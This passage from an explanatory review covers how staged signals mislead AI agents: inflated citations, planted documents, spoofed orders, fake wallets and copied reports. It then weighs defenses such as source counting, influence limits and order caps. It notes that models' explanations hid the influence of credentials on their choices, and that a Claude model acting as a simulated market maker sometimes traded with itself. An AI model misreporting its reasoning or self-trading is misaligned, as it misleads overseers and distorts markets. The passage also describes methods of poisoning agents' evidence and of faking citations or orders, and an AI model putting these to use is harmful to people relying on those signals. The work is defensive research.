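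The models favored many of the same papers, even when the models came from different developers, and their choices depended mainly on the title and abstract. The models may have recognized some of the papers. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), GPT-4o mini identified who wrote six out of ten recent papers until the researchers reworded the titles and abstracts. The models may also favor a certain kind of abstract, in which case a manipulator might gain more from careful wording than from extra citations.

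### The same paper with different credentials

To isolate the effect of credentials, researchers have to change them without changing the paper. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 250 computer-science questions, each with ten papers from which the model had to recommend one. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, venue and citation count, and its authors' affiliations and h-indices. An author's h-index is the largest number h for which the author has h papers with at least h citations each.

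In one condition, the researchers swapped these credentials between high- and low-ranking papers. In another, they inflated the credentials of middle-ranking papers, giving them three to five times as many citations, high h-indices, elite affiliations and top venues. The table shows which papers the models recommended, grouped by the papers' real standing.

| Credentials shown | Top papers | Middle papers | Low papers | Recent papers |
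|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 52.1% | 20.8% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| Swapped | 32.5% | 29.0% | 20.2% | 18.3% |
| Inflated for middle papers | 49.1% | 22.8% | 12.0% | 16.1% |
| For comparison, share of candidates | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |

The top papers lost more than a third of their recommendations when credentials were swapped, although their titles and abstracts stayed the same. The study's headline result, that 39.2% of recommendations changed after a swap, is harder to interpret. The models ran at their default settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

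Inflating credentials is closer to what a manipulator would do, but it had little effect. The middle papers gained only two percentage points when every credential was inflated at once, and they still had to compete with top papers that kept their real credentials. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the inflated papers slightly less often than random selection would have, while Qwen 2.5, a small open model, chose them 1.43 times as often as random selection would have.

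The citation count alone probably matters even less. In a pilot with three small models, Jinadu and colleagues estimated how much each credential contributed, giving the paper's citation count a weight of 0.14, compared with 0.35 for the venue and 0.48 for two measures of the authors' h-indices combined. An h-index is calculated from citations, so inflating an author's whole record may work better than inflating one paper's count.

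Jinadu and colleagues call any change caused by credentials a bias, but a reader who can see only a paper's abstract has good reason to consider where the paper appeared. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that models often do this sensibly. When the researchers attached different venues to equivalent papers, models chose the one labeled *The New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the subject was health and 19% if it was computer vision. They also consistently preferred venues with a higher h5-index, which applies the h-index to a journal's or conference's papers from the past five years. Someone who can fake a credential can exploit even a sensible preference for it.

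A model's explanation may not reveal that credentials influenced it. When Jinadu and colleagues told models to ignore prestige and judge only the abstract, the share of explanations that mentioned credentials fell from 31.6% to 7.6%, but the share of recommendations that changed after a swap fell only from 44.2% to 31.4%.

### Models as judges

Models that judge other people's work respond to who supposedly produced it, just as some models adopted an analyst's rating. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), attributing a paper to a "world-leading lab" instead of a lesser-known institution raised its review scores by an average of 0.25 points. *The Silent Judge* (2025) changed the labels on pairs of answers and found that models favored answers attributed to experts, other people, language models and unknown sources, in that order.

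Adding references to an answer has less consistent effects. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), padding answers with genuine references did not raise their scores from GPT-4o mini, which often called the references unnecessary and lowered the score. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) tested seven models on 220,564 prompts and found that attaching a citation to a claim made every model hallucinate more, whether the citation was real or invented. The effect was largest when an invented citation accompanied a true claim. Trust in the citation can't easily explain this, because a model that trusted it would have accepted a true claim.

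### Buying and inventing citations

For *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues invented a researcher at a nonexistent university and used ChatGPT to write 20 papers under his name. They uploaded the papers to three preprint servers, which host research before peer review. Google Scholar, a search engine for research, soon credited him with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, the totals that 20 papers produce if each cites the other 19. He became the site's 36th most cited researcher on fake news.

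The researchers then bought him 50 more citations for $300 from a company that also offered 100 for $500. Four papers containing the citations appeared within 33 days, and a fifth after 40. Four of the five came out in the same special issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry.

These prices are misleading for someone who wants to promote a single paper, because each citing paper can add only one to its count. The five papers apparently produced 50 citations by each citing all ten papers the researchers had submitted, so each of those ten gained only about five. Raising one paper's count by 50 would take 50 citing papers. Language models make those cheap to write, and posting them as preprints is enough if the database counts preprints.

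This may already be happening. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes preprints that closely paraphrased real papers, listed invented authors and added irrelevant references. Fifteen of them, on the server SSRN, cited the same conference paper. At the time, 87 of that paper's 91 citations came from preprint servers. The researchers whose counts rose denied any involvement, and nobody has established who uploaded the fakes. Anyone can inflate another person's count, whether to promote the work or to make its author look dishonest.

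The commercial supply of citations is growing too. ALPSP's *Citation manipulation is on the rise* reports that paper mills, businesses that produce fake research to order, now sell guaranteed citations in packages of 10, 25 or 50. For *The Google Scholar Experiment*, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013) inflated Google Scholar's citation counts with false papers. Twelve years later, in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, Richardson (2025) saw no sign that the site had acted against such manipulation, even after a cat named Larry became highly cited there.

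It is less clear whether fake citations would reach the databases that agents use. The two systems described earlier search Semantic Scholar, not Google Scholar. Ibrahim and colleagues compared five authors who had suspicious citation records with similar authors who didn't. In each author's peak year, Scopus, which vets the journals it covers, omitted 96% of the suspicious authors' Google Scholar citations and 43% of the others'. A stricter database would therefore block much of this manipulation, but perhaps not the purchased citations, because the seller said that 14 of its 22 journals were in Scopus.

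### Citations compared with trades

Planted citations take effect more slowly than fake orders, which a spoofer can place and cancel in less than a second. The purchased citations took more than a month to appear. Uploading a fake paper is faster. When Al-Sinani and Mitchell (2025) put one on the research-sharing site ResearchGate for *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation*, the citation counts of the papers it cited rose within 24 hours. Even a day is too slow to exploit a momentary opportunity, but planted citations can mislead agents for years. Unlike a fake order, a planted citation costs nothing to leave in place, and it can outlast the paper that contains it. One preprint server deleted the invented researcher's papers after two weeks, but Google Scholar kept counting the citations in them.

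Citations from honest researchers are also weaker evidence than honest trades, because a researcher who cites a bad paper usually loses nothing, while a trader who is wrong loses money. A follower that weighted evidence by how much it costs to fake would therefore give a citation less weight than a completed trade. As with fake downloads, nobody can profit by betting against an inflated citation count.

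Citations are easier to check than orders because a follower can often open the citing paper. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 50 papers that heavily cited the suspicious authors. In 18 of them, every reference to the author appeared in the bibliography but never in the text, which a citation count doesn't show.

### The experiment nobody has done

No published study appears to show that inflated citations changed a research agent's conclusion. The full attack is an inference from separate findings that people can manufacture citations, that some agents select papers by citation count, and that models respond to apparent authority.

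Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*. They studied agents that search for sources, read them and write long reports. For each of 100 tasks, they invented a false conclusion and added documents supporting it to the agent's search results. None of the reports endorsed the conclusion when there was no such document, but an average of 54.7% did when there was a single one, across six combinations of software and model.

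Reports adopted the false conclusion more often when the documents looked like papers from prestigious institutions (61.0%) than when they looked like papers from obscure institutions (46.2%) or social media posts from prestigious ones (37.5%). Prestige made a much larger difference for Gemini Deep Research (54% against 8%), but the researchers had to give it the documents directly instead of letting it find them.

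Zhu and colleagues didn't vary citation counts, but one of their results suggests how a count might matter. Agents adopted the false conclusion about equally often whether the documents appeared near the top or the bottom of the search results, so a paper already in the results may gain little from ranking higher. Citations could still help a paper get into the results, especially in a system that keeps only 8 to 15 references.

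Researchers could test directly whether inflated citations mislead agents by using a private copy of a scholarly database, so that no fake research reached the public. For each question, they would add a paper with a false conclusion and randomly give it 3, 50 or 500 citations, leaving its text, authors, venue and date unchanged. Some agents would receive a fixed set of papers with the counts visible, which would show whether the number affects their judgment. Others would search a database that ranked papers by citations but hid the counts, which would show the effect of changing only which papers they find.

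The main outcome would be the share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion. If that share were 50% at the lowest citation count, the researchers would need roughly 400 independent reports at each count to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 60%. They could also include the citing papers, some plausible and some obviously planted, and record whether the agents opened them.

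## Defenses in the design of the agent

An agent that ignores other actors is immune to staged behavior, but it also learns nothing from honest behavior. A useful defense has to give up less information than that. It should also have been tested and keep working once manipulators know about it.

### Two repairs to order-book learners

The learning traders in Wang, Wellman and colleagues' simulated market overbid because they count fake buy orders as evidence that low bids fail. The researchers tried two fixes in markets with 64 traders and a manipulator who buys cheaply, places fake buy orders and then sells.

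The first defense makes a learner ignore all orders at one price level on each side of the order book. Spoofers usually place fake orders just behind the best price, so the learner ignores the second level. When there is no spoofing, this barely reduces the learner's earnings. In the calmest of three markets, learners earned an average of 658 units whether or not they used the second level, and 650 if they ignored the best prices instead.

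Skipping the second level almost eliminated the price distortion caused by fake orders placed there. A manipulator who knew about this change would move the fake orders further back. The table shows what the manipulator earned against ordinary learners with the orders at each level.

| Market | No fake orders | Behind the best bid | Behind the second-best bid | Behind the third-best bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
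| Calm | 483 | 525 | 494 | 488 |
| Moderate | 295 | 356 | 312 | 299 |
| Volatile | 253 | 295 | 264 | 268 |

The researchers did not test the moved orders against repaired learners. But a learner that skips the second level still reads the levels behind it, so the profits from the moved orders give a rough idea of what an informed manipulator could earn. In the calm market, moving the orders back one level cuts the spoofing gain from 42 units to 11. Across the three markets, the best alternative position leaves the manipulator with 26% to 36% of the original gain.

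Traders may not adopt the repair, however. When the researchers let traders choose among strategies with the spoofer present, they found 15 combinations in which nobody could gain by switching, and in seven of these no trader used the repair. One likely reason is that a trader who ignores fake orders still faces prices that other traders' mistaken bids have raised.

The second repair shifts the learner's final price by a small random amount without changing how it reads the order book. Learners that lowered their bids to counter the overbidding that fake buy orders cause earned much less. Shifts toward slightly higher bids and lower asking prices raised learners' earnings because they traded sooner. Fake orders still pushed prices up at first, but the effect faded faster.

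The next table gives the traders' combined gains in the calm market when all 64 used the same short-memory strategy. Each figure is uncertain by about 45 units either way.

| Strategy | Without spoofing | With spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 41,656 | 41,347 |
| Skips the second price level | 41,737 | 41,737 |
| Shifts its price by up to 10 units | 42,595 | 42,560 |
| Does both | 42,599 | 42,598 |

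The price shift mainly improves trading in general, since most of its benefit appears even without a spoofer. In the more volatile markets, spoofing still reduced the gains of traders that used only the shift. Traders that could combine both repairs did about equally well with and without spoofing in all three markets. The researchers acknowledge that these results come from a simulation in which the spoofer had only a few strategies.

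### A copy-trading system with three agents

Luo and colleagues designed their defense for copy traders, who must decide which purchases to copy. When a wallet buys a meme coin for the first time, their system predicts whether the wallet will profit from it. The system uses three GPT-4o agents. One examines the wallet's history, another examines the coin and signs of manipulation, and the third examines the timing of the purchase.

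The researchers gave each agent a few worked examples that apply conditions drawn partly from professional traders. For example, the wallet should have a positive average return that is unlikely to be luck, and the coin's price chart should not look mechanically regular. Each agent answers true or false. The system then combines the probabilities that the model assigned to "true" for the three agents, using weights tuned on earlier data.

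Luo and colleagues put the trading records of 6,000 coins in chronological order and kept the last 15% for the final test. In that test, as reported earlier, the selected wallets returned 14% per coin and their copiers an estimated 3%, while anyone copying the wallets chosen by three statistical models lost money. One of these models, XGBoost, was better overall at ranking profitable purchases above unprofitable ones, but this did not help people copying its chosen wallets, who needed purchases profitable enough to cover the extra cost of copying.

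With all the agents in place, the copier gained 3%. It lost about 7% without the wallet agent and about 6% without the coin agent, but still gained 1% without the timing agent. The coin agent clearly matters, but these results don't show that detecting manipulation produced the profit. The statistical models received the same four indicators of bot activity and still lost money for copiers. Unlike the language models, they did not receive price charts or comments, which may explain the difference.

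The system doesn't try to avoid every staged coin, because Luo and colleagues want copiers to take advantage of fake attention when it is profitable. A copier can make money on a staged coin by selling before the other buyers do, so a positive return doesn't prove that the system detected the deception.

The test used historical data, so no manipulator could adapt to the system. Some of the system's rules look easy to evade. To detect bump bots, which fake trading activity, it divides the number of reversed trades by one plus the change in the wallet's holding, and flags scores of 50 or more as suspicious. A bot that makes 100 reversed trades and ends with the same holding scores 100, but if it keeps two extra coins, it scores 33 and is not flagged.

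The test for luck has a similar weakness, because roughly 5% of wallets that trade at random and break even on average would pass it by chance. A manipulator with a thousand such wallets would have about 50 to choose from, although the other conditions would exclude some of them. The estimate also assumes a single copier. If many people used the system, they would bid against one another for the same coins, and a 3% margin could easily disappear.

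### Resisting wrong peers and accepting right ones

Designers can instruct an agent built on a language model not to follow the crowd. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured the drawbacks of such instructions in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*. They tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge (MMLU) and difficult science (GPQA), and on questions that ask for short facts (SimpleQA).

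Each model first answered every question alone. If its answer was right, the researchers named a wrong answer and told the model that a group of peers unanimously preferred it. Resistance is the share of these questions on which the model kept its correct answer. If its first answer was wrong, the researchers said the same about the right answer. Receptivity is the share of these questions on which the model switched to the right answer.

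| Question set | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| GPQA | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA | 17.8% | 94.3% |

The models relied on their peers most when they were least able to check an answer, which is sensible if peers are honest. Models that answered more MMLU questions correctly on their own also gave in to their peers less often. The number of parameters made no difference within the range tested.

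Hussain and Nielbo then tried six defenses. The table shows how five of them changed resistance and receptivity, in percentage points. The sixth, Question Distillation, followed the same pattern as the first four.

| Defense | MMLU: resistance | MMLU: receptivity | GPQA: resistance | GPQA: receptivity | SimpleQA: resistance | SimpleQA: receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a peer with a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
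| Give the model a more independent persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 | +5.4 | −6.4 |
| Ask it to reflect on its answer | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 | +10.0 | −8.0 |
| Ask it to change its answer only for a reason it can name | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 | +5.1 | −5.6 |
| Ask it to reason step by step | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 | +5.9 | −7.3 |

Every defense that demanded an immediate answer increased resistance but reduced receptivity. On a graph of resistance against receptivity, these defenses and the undefended models lie close to a straight line, which accounts for 80% to 90% of the variation. Hussain and Nielbo wrote the instruction about naming a reason to improve both measures, but it failed to do so. Their explanation is that an instruction can make a model favor its own answer but adds no information about whether the peers are right.

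Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the crowd misleads the model. Suppose that in m cases the model is right and its peers are wrong, and in h cases the model is wrong and its peers are right. On MMLU, asking for reflection increases the number of correct answers only if

7.9 × m > 15.3 × h

so the crowd would have to threaten a correct answer almost twice as often as it offered to correct a wrong one. On SimpleQA, a ratio of 0.8 is enough. The same instruction can therefore help an agent that often meets staged signals and harm one that rarely does.

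Step-by-step reasoning improved both measures in some subjects. In the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, it raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. In the 37 subjects that depend on recall, it changed little. It was no better than the other defenses on GPQA, where these models usually fail to complete a correct derivation. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after noticing the pattern, but someone who knew only their written criterion classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

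The peers in this experiment were scripted and stated their answers openly, whereas a follower usually sees only purchases or counts. The study also tested only prompts, so training on examples of both right and wrong peers might still improve both measures.

### Judging before seeing the crowd

Hussain and Nielbo recommend that when an agent can work out a task on its own, it should do so before seeing its peers' answers. Their experiment doesn't test this order, because the models saw the peers' answers before they started to reason. The order may matter, since in research they cite, a suggested answer influenced a model's reasoning without appearing in that reasoning.

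Having an agent answer before it sees its peers' answers is not enough if it can change its answer afterward. Models in Qu and colleagues' experiment answered first, then abandoned 63% of their correct answers when their peers unanimously gave a wrong one. A stricter rule would let an agent change its first judgment only after finding new evidence, such as a failed test of a software package. No published experiment appears to have tried this rule.

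The rule takes computing time, but an agent that looks at the crowd afterwards loses no information. Much of the benefit would go to other followers. In the song market studied by Hashemi and colleagues, a recommendation made without popularity counts reflected only the agent's own reading. If a system published only the choices agents made before seeing the counts, the totals would remain a sum of separate judgments, and an early lead could not attract further choices. Fake accounts could still inflate the totals, so this protects followers from cascades more than from staging.

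### Counting sources instead of accounts

When one person runs several Sybil accounts, an agent that copies them counts that person's decision several times. The obvious remedy is to count independent sources instead of accounts. The best test of this idea concerns news reports.

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four language models false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented news outlets. The models could not know anything about these people, so they could judge the claims only by the reports. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

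| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three reworded reports, with a similar note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 57% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 36% |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently used the information that the reports had a common source, and even it accepted a third of the claims when the wording varied. Telling a model where its evidence comes from is therefore an unreliable defense.

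*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more favorable picture, reporting that most models strongly discount exact repetitions. The names attached to the copies may explain part of the difference. Llama accepted none of the false claims when all three copies came from one outlet, but accepted 71% when each came from a different outlet. A manipulator using fake accounts would benefit from this weakness, because the accounts always supply different names.

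A program can also remove the copies before they reach the model. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) proposes grouping records by their common source, so that extra copies can't add weight regardless of the model used. Somebody has to supply the sources for this method. Metales and colleagues instead tried to detect copies from their text and gave the model one report from each group.

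Metales and colleagues' first detector looked for similar wording. It caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but missed all 600 articles that three language models had reworded. Their second detector therefore checked whether a later report added any names that were not in an earlier, similar one. An attacker who knows about this check can invent names. To test this, they inserted false claims into 15,084 real articles and ran both detectors.

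| Model | No defense | Defense against copies | Defense against rewordings | Defense against rewordings with invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4 | 57–67% accepted | 9% | 14% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 | 56–62% accepted | 7% | 9% | 25% |

The defense weakened against an adaptive attacker but still blocked about half of the false claims that the models would otherwise have accepted. It also lowered the models' acceptance of true claims by 2.4 and 10 percentage points. The second detector recognized only 17% of real articles that journalists had derived from a common source.

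Metales and colleagues found no solution for sources that coordinate without copying one another. Sybil accounts that buy a coin or star a project are sources of this type, and they leave no text to compare, so a follower would have to look for shared funding or suspicious timing. Luo and colleagues flag wallets that buy within five blocks of a coin's launch, but a manipulator could evade this rule by waiting about two and a half seconds. No published test appears to measure how well a follower of purchases or downloads performs when it counts sources.

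### Weighting actions by the cost of faking them

A follower could give more weight to actions that are expensive to fake. The relevant cost is what a manipulator would lose, which can be far less than the amount traded. Someone who buys $1,000 worth of a meme coin on Pump.fun and sells it straight back loses about $20 in fees if nobody else trades in between.

The designer also has to compare the cost of faking a signal with the gain from it. The consultants who spent at least $250,000 on copies of their own book could have recovered that sum with nine extra speeches at $30,000 each, so a reader would have been wrong to trust the bestseller list on the grounds that such purchases are expensive.

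The profit condition from earlier shows how much weight is safe. If a follower's response is proportional to the weight w it gives an action, staging doesn't pay as long as

w ≤ (cost of staging + expected penalty) / (manipulator's gain at full weight)

Suppose a fake purchase costs $200, goes unpunished, and would earn a manipulator $1,000 if followers gave it full weight. Faking is then profitable only if followers give such purchases a weight above 0.2.

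This differs from the discount weight, which depends on how many fakes there are. If a weight of 0.2 drives out all the fakes, every remaining purchase deserves full weight, but the rule works only if the follower keeps the weight at 0.2. A program can do this more easily than a person. The drawback is that the follower permanently underuses honest purchases.

Knowing the rule does not help manipulators if the designer has estimated their profits correctly. Estimating them is difficult when the profits come from elsewhere, as with the traders who pushed the price of bitcoin to win bets on Polymarket. No published experiment appears to test a follower that weights actions this way.

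### Learning from past outcomes

A follower can also wait to see the outcomes and trust the accounts that proved right. The strongest theoretical result on this is in Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, which is about a system that uses other people's ratings to predict how much a person will like an item. Once the person has rated the item, the system can work out whether each earlier rating improved or worsened its prediction.

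The Influence Limiter algorithm gives every new account a tiny allowance for the damage its ratings can do to predictions. The allowance grows when the account's ratings improve predictions and shrinks when they make predictions worse, and no rating can do more damage than the allowance permits. To limit the total damage from n fake accounts to c, the designer gives each account a starting allowance of c/n. Even attackers who know the rule can increase their allowance only by making the system more accurate, so their net damage never exceeds c.

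Honest newcomers start with the same small allowance, so the system ignores part of what they know. The information lost per honest rater grows with log(n/c). If c is 1, a system that guards against a million fake accounts may lose twice as much as one that guards against a thousand. Resnick and Sami prove that no other algorithm can avoid this trade-off, because an informed newcomer looks like a random guesser until it has rated many items. A system safe against an unlimited number of fake accounts would therefore have to ignore every rater.

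The guarantee covers only the immediate error in each prediction. It doesn't cover a rating's effect on later predictions, after more ratings have come in, which Resnick and Sami name as an open problem. It also treats all items alike, so a manipulator could build up an allowance on items that hardly matter and use it where a lot of money is at stake. Measuring damage in money instead of prediction errors would make this harder. The attacker who robbed the JaredFromSubway bot used a similar tactic, first letting the bot win small amounts.

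Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested a simpler version with language models. Five agents answered questions together, and three of them had instructions to introduce subtle errors. Every agent started with the same credibility score. After each question, a stronger model judged the group's answer, and the system adjusted the scores according to how much each agent had contributed:

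new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × reward)

The reward ranged from −1 for a misleading answer to 1 for a good one. The system then gave more weight to agents with higher scores. This raised accuracy in nearly every combination of model, task and communication pattern, though in one case accuracy fell by 7 points. Agents running Qwen2.5, for example, improved from 65% to 75.5% on school mathematics problems.

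The faulty agents in these runs never tried to earn trust before abusing it, so the experiment doesn't show how well the scores would work against a manipulator that did. The method also needs a reliable judge. A trading agent soon learns whether a copied trade made money, but a research agent may never find out whether a heavily cited paper was wrong.

If accounts are too short-lived to have a record, a follower can still estimate the overall share of fakes by investigating a random sample of past buyers. If 31% of buyers are fake, a sample of 50 will usually give an estimate within 13 percentage points of the truth, and a sample of 500 will usually give one within four. But manipulators can hold back during the measurement, so the follower would have to keep checking. No published test appears to cover a follower that sets its discount weight this way.

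### Capping the response

Finally, a designer can limit how much an unverified signal can change what the agent does. A copy-trading program, for example, might spend no more than a small fixed sum on each purchase it copies. The cap works even if everybody knows about it, but the program also misses most of the profit from copying honest traders. The Influence Limiter is a similar cap that loosens as an account proves reliable. Resnick and Sami also mention a voting rule by Wagman and Conitzer that limits each voter's effect on the outcome when fake voters cost something to create. Both methods have theoretical support, but no published experiment appears to test a cap in a trading, shopping or coding agent.

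A cap that protects one follower may not protect a large group. Take the Pump.fun formula from the discussion of copy trading, with 100 SOL and 1,000 coins in reserve. A manipulator spends 5 SOL on giving a wallet a convincing record, then uses it to buy 100 coins for 11.11 SOL. Followers that trust such records each copy the purchase with at most 0.05 SOL, and the manipulator sells. If the followers spend M altogether, the reserve contains S = 111.11 + M when the manipulator sells, and the sale brings in

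100S² / (100,000 + 100S)

The table shows the manipulator's result after the 1% fee on each trade and the 5 SOL spent on the record.

| Followers | Total they spend | Proceeds of the sale | Manipulator's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 SOL | 11.12 SOL | −5.21 SOL |
| 100 | 5 SOL | 12.08 SOL | −4.26 SOL |
| 1,000 | 50 SOL | 22.36 SOL | +5.91 SOL |
| 5,000 | 250 SOL | 95.80 SOL | +78.62 SOL |

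The scheme can't make a profit from a single follower, because the manipulator can take at most the 0.05 SOL the follower puts in, and the record alone costs a hundred times as much. But the manipulator pays for the record only once, however many followers it convinces. With this purchase, the scheme becomes profitable at a little over 500 followers.

The followers may not notice. If all 1,000 followers sell after the manipulator, each loses about 0.011 SOL on average. That is 22% of the sum it risked, but it is too little for most owners to investigate, and each owner would think the cap had worked.

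The scheme is unprofitable whatever the manipulator buys only if the followers together risk no more than the 5 SOL that the record costs. With 5,000 followers, that means a cap of 0.001 SOL each, which would make copying almost pointless. The designer of a popular program at least knows roughly how many copies are in use, but someone who writes a program for personal use can't know how many other people have chosen the same rule.

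Followers could also differ in what they trust. If the 5,000 followers formed 50 groups of 100, and each group required a different kind of record, the manipulator could take at most 5 SOL with one record, which is no more than the record cost to create. Convincing all 50 groups would cost 250 SOL, as much as all the followers together could lose. Agents that run on the same language model with the same instructions lack this protection, because a record that convinces one will probably convince the rest.

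## Defenses in markets and platforms

An exchange, shop or software registry can change what every follower sees and how much a manipulator must spend to deceive them, whereas the designer of a follower can change only that follower. Polymarket, for example, made it unprofitable to push the price at the last second when it began settling its bitcoin contract on an average price. Such measures also affect honest participants, so their side effects matter as much as their effectiveness.

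### Hiding the best prices

Spoofers usually place their fake orders just behind the best price. *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, by Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, proposes making that position harder to find. The exchange hides the K best price levels on each side of the order book and displays the rest. Hidden orders still trade as usual.

In the order book used earlier to illustrate spoofing, if K is 1, the exchange hides the bid at $101.01 and the ask at $101.03, so the highest visible bid is $100.99. With an open book, the spoofer would bid $101.00, one cent behind the best bid. With that bid hidden, the spoofer can't tell whether $101.00 would itself be the best bid. If it were, the exchange would hide the order, which would then mislead nobody and be first in line to trade. The safe choice is $100.98, just behind the highest visible bid. But a fake order there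 makes learning traders doubt only bids of $100.98 or less, so it does little to raise what they offer.

Hiding prices also withholds genuine information. Wang, Wellman and colleagues measured both effects in the same kind of simulated market they used to test the repaired learners. Hiding price levels greatly reduced the distortion from fake orders. When everyone could choose a strategy, it also made spoofing rarer in most settings and eliminated it in some.

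In calm and moderately volatile markets, traders earned more with one or two hidden levels than with a fully visible book. In the most volatile market, hiding even one level did more harm than good, because orders were often out of date by the time they became visible. Hiding four levels could also lead many traders to stop learning from the book.

A manipulator can try to uncover a hidden bid by placing a one-unit buy order above the highest visible bid. If this probe is higher than the hidden bid, the exchange hides the probe and displays the previously hidden bid. The manipulator then cancels the probe and places its fake order just below the revealed price. If the probe is too high, it trades with a hidden seller and leaves the manipulator with another unit to sell.

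Wang, Wellman and colleagues conclude that the effort and risk of probing generally exceed the gains. The evidence is strongest in the calm market with one hidden level, where probing was profitable only with at least nine attempts per time step. In the moderate market, one to three attempts were enough if the manipulator chose the right price increment. That was difficult because profits changed erratically with the increment. Frequent cancellations would also make a real manipulator conspicuous.

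The closest evidence from a real exchange is in *Microstructure-based manipulation* (Lee, Eom and Park, 2013). Investors on the Korea Exchange placed orders that had little chance of trading but, under the disclosure rule at the time, created the impression of a large order imbalance. These orders became far less frequent after the exchange changed the rule. This suggests that disclosure rules affect spoofing, although it doesn't test whether hiding the best prices would.

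### Charging for cancellations

An exchange could also charge traders for canceling orders. In the earlier example, the spoofer cancels an order for 200 shares to gain three cents, so a fee of 0.015 cents per canceled share would equal the gain. But honest traders also cancel orders, so they would pay the fee too. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that traders cancel 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq and that the typical order lasts less than a second.

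If orders are of similar size, a market maker with that cancellation rate withdraws 19 shares for each one it trades. The fee would cost it about 0.29 cents per traded share. In the example's order book, buying at the bid and selling at the ask earns one cent per traded share, so the fee would take more than a quarter of that. A spoofer who sold 300 shares instead of three behind the same fake order would gain $3. Deterring that spoofer would require a fee a hundred times as high, which would put the market maker out of business.

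Critics of cancellation fees warn that the fees discourage honest traders from supplying liquidity. Wang and colleagues also cite work suggesting that fees could slow a market's recovery from a crash. Lower liquidity could even help the remaining spoofers, since simulated spoofers earned more in illiquid markets in a study by Gu and colleagues.

### Limiting displayed orders

An exchange or broker can instead limit the quantity one account displays, which limits how far its waiting orders can move the price. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compares several controls in a simulated order book. It measures orders against the reference depth, the typical quantity that other traders offer at the best bid and ask.

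- **Per-order check:** rejects any waiting order larger than twice the reference depth. It also limits an account to two price levels on each side and stops it from trading with itself.
- **Combined cap:** limits the total size of an account's waiting orders on each side, usually to twice the reference depth.
- **Throttle:** blocks new orders from an account that has canceled more than 90% of its recent ones.

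A manipulator can get around a size limit on single orders by splitting them. For example, the limit might reject one order for 60 units but accept six orders for 10 units each at the same price. A cap on the combined size of the orders prevents this.

Nandi and colleagues used search programs to look for split-order schemes that benefit from moving the price without triggering an alarm. They compared the best schemes found with and without a cap, and estimate that a cap at twice the reference depth reduced this benefit by 37% to 44%, while a cap at the reference depth reduced it by 59% to 67%. These figures are rough because the researchers picked the best schemes after seeing the test results. The figures also measure the benefit from moving the price rather than profit, and the schemes lost money overall on the trades they used.

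How well a size cap works depends on how prices react to large displayed orders. When only orders near the best price counted, the looser cap removed at most about a quarter of the benefit of manipulation. In a separate simulator where prices moved only through other traders' reactions, displaying six times the reference depth had no more effect than displaying the reference depth itself. If real markets work that way, a cap prevents less than the main estimates suggest.

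The looser cap barely affected programs that execute customers' orders. One patient market maker lost 31% of its trading volume, but its profit didn't change detectably. The stricter cap shut out two larger market makers almost entirely and cut the filled share of one execution program's order by 20 percentage points. The throttle also reduced an honest large market maker's volume by about 9%.

The controls also affected language-model traders. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as a market maker without the controls, it traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions, which an observer could mistake for wash trading. The controls prevented self-trading but cut the model's two-sided trading by about 15%, mainly because it tried to quote at more price levels than they allowed.

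### Making ratings and downloads harder to fake

A shop can require proof of purchase before it counts a review. The cost to a manipulator depends on who is cheating. Suppose a product costs $20 and the shop takes a 15% commission. A seller who pays friends to buy the product gets most of the money back, so each fake review costs about $3 plus shipping and the friend's reward. A competitor who posts a bad review spends $20, less any refund or resale value. Verification therefore protects better against sabotage than against self-promotion.

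Lerman, Rigbi and Dover's *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) found a pattern consistent with sabotage on the review site Trustpilot. It used 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024, about 60% of them verified, to compare the weeks before and after OpenAI released new models or cut prices. After these events, the average unverified rating fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ratings. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. New models, not price cuts, drove the change.

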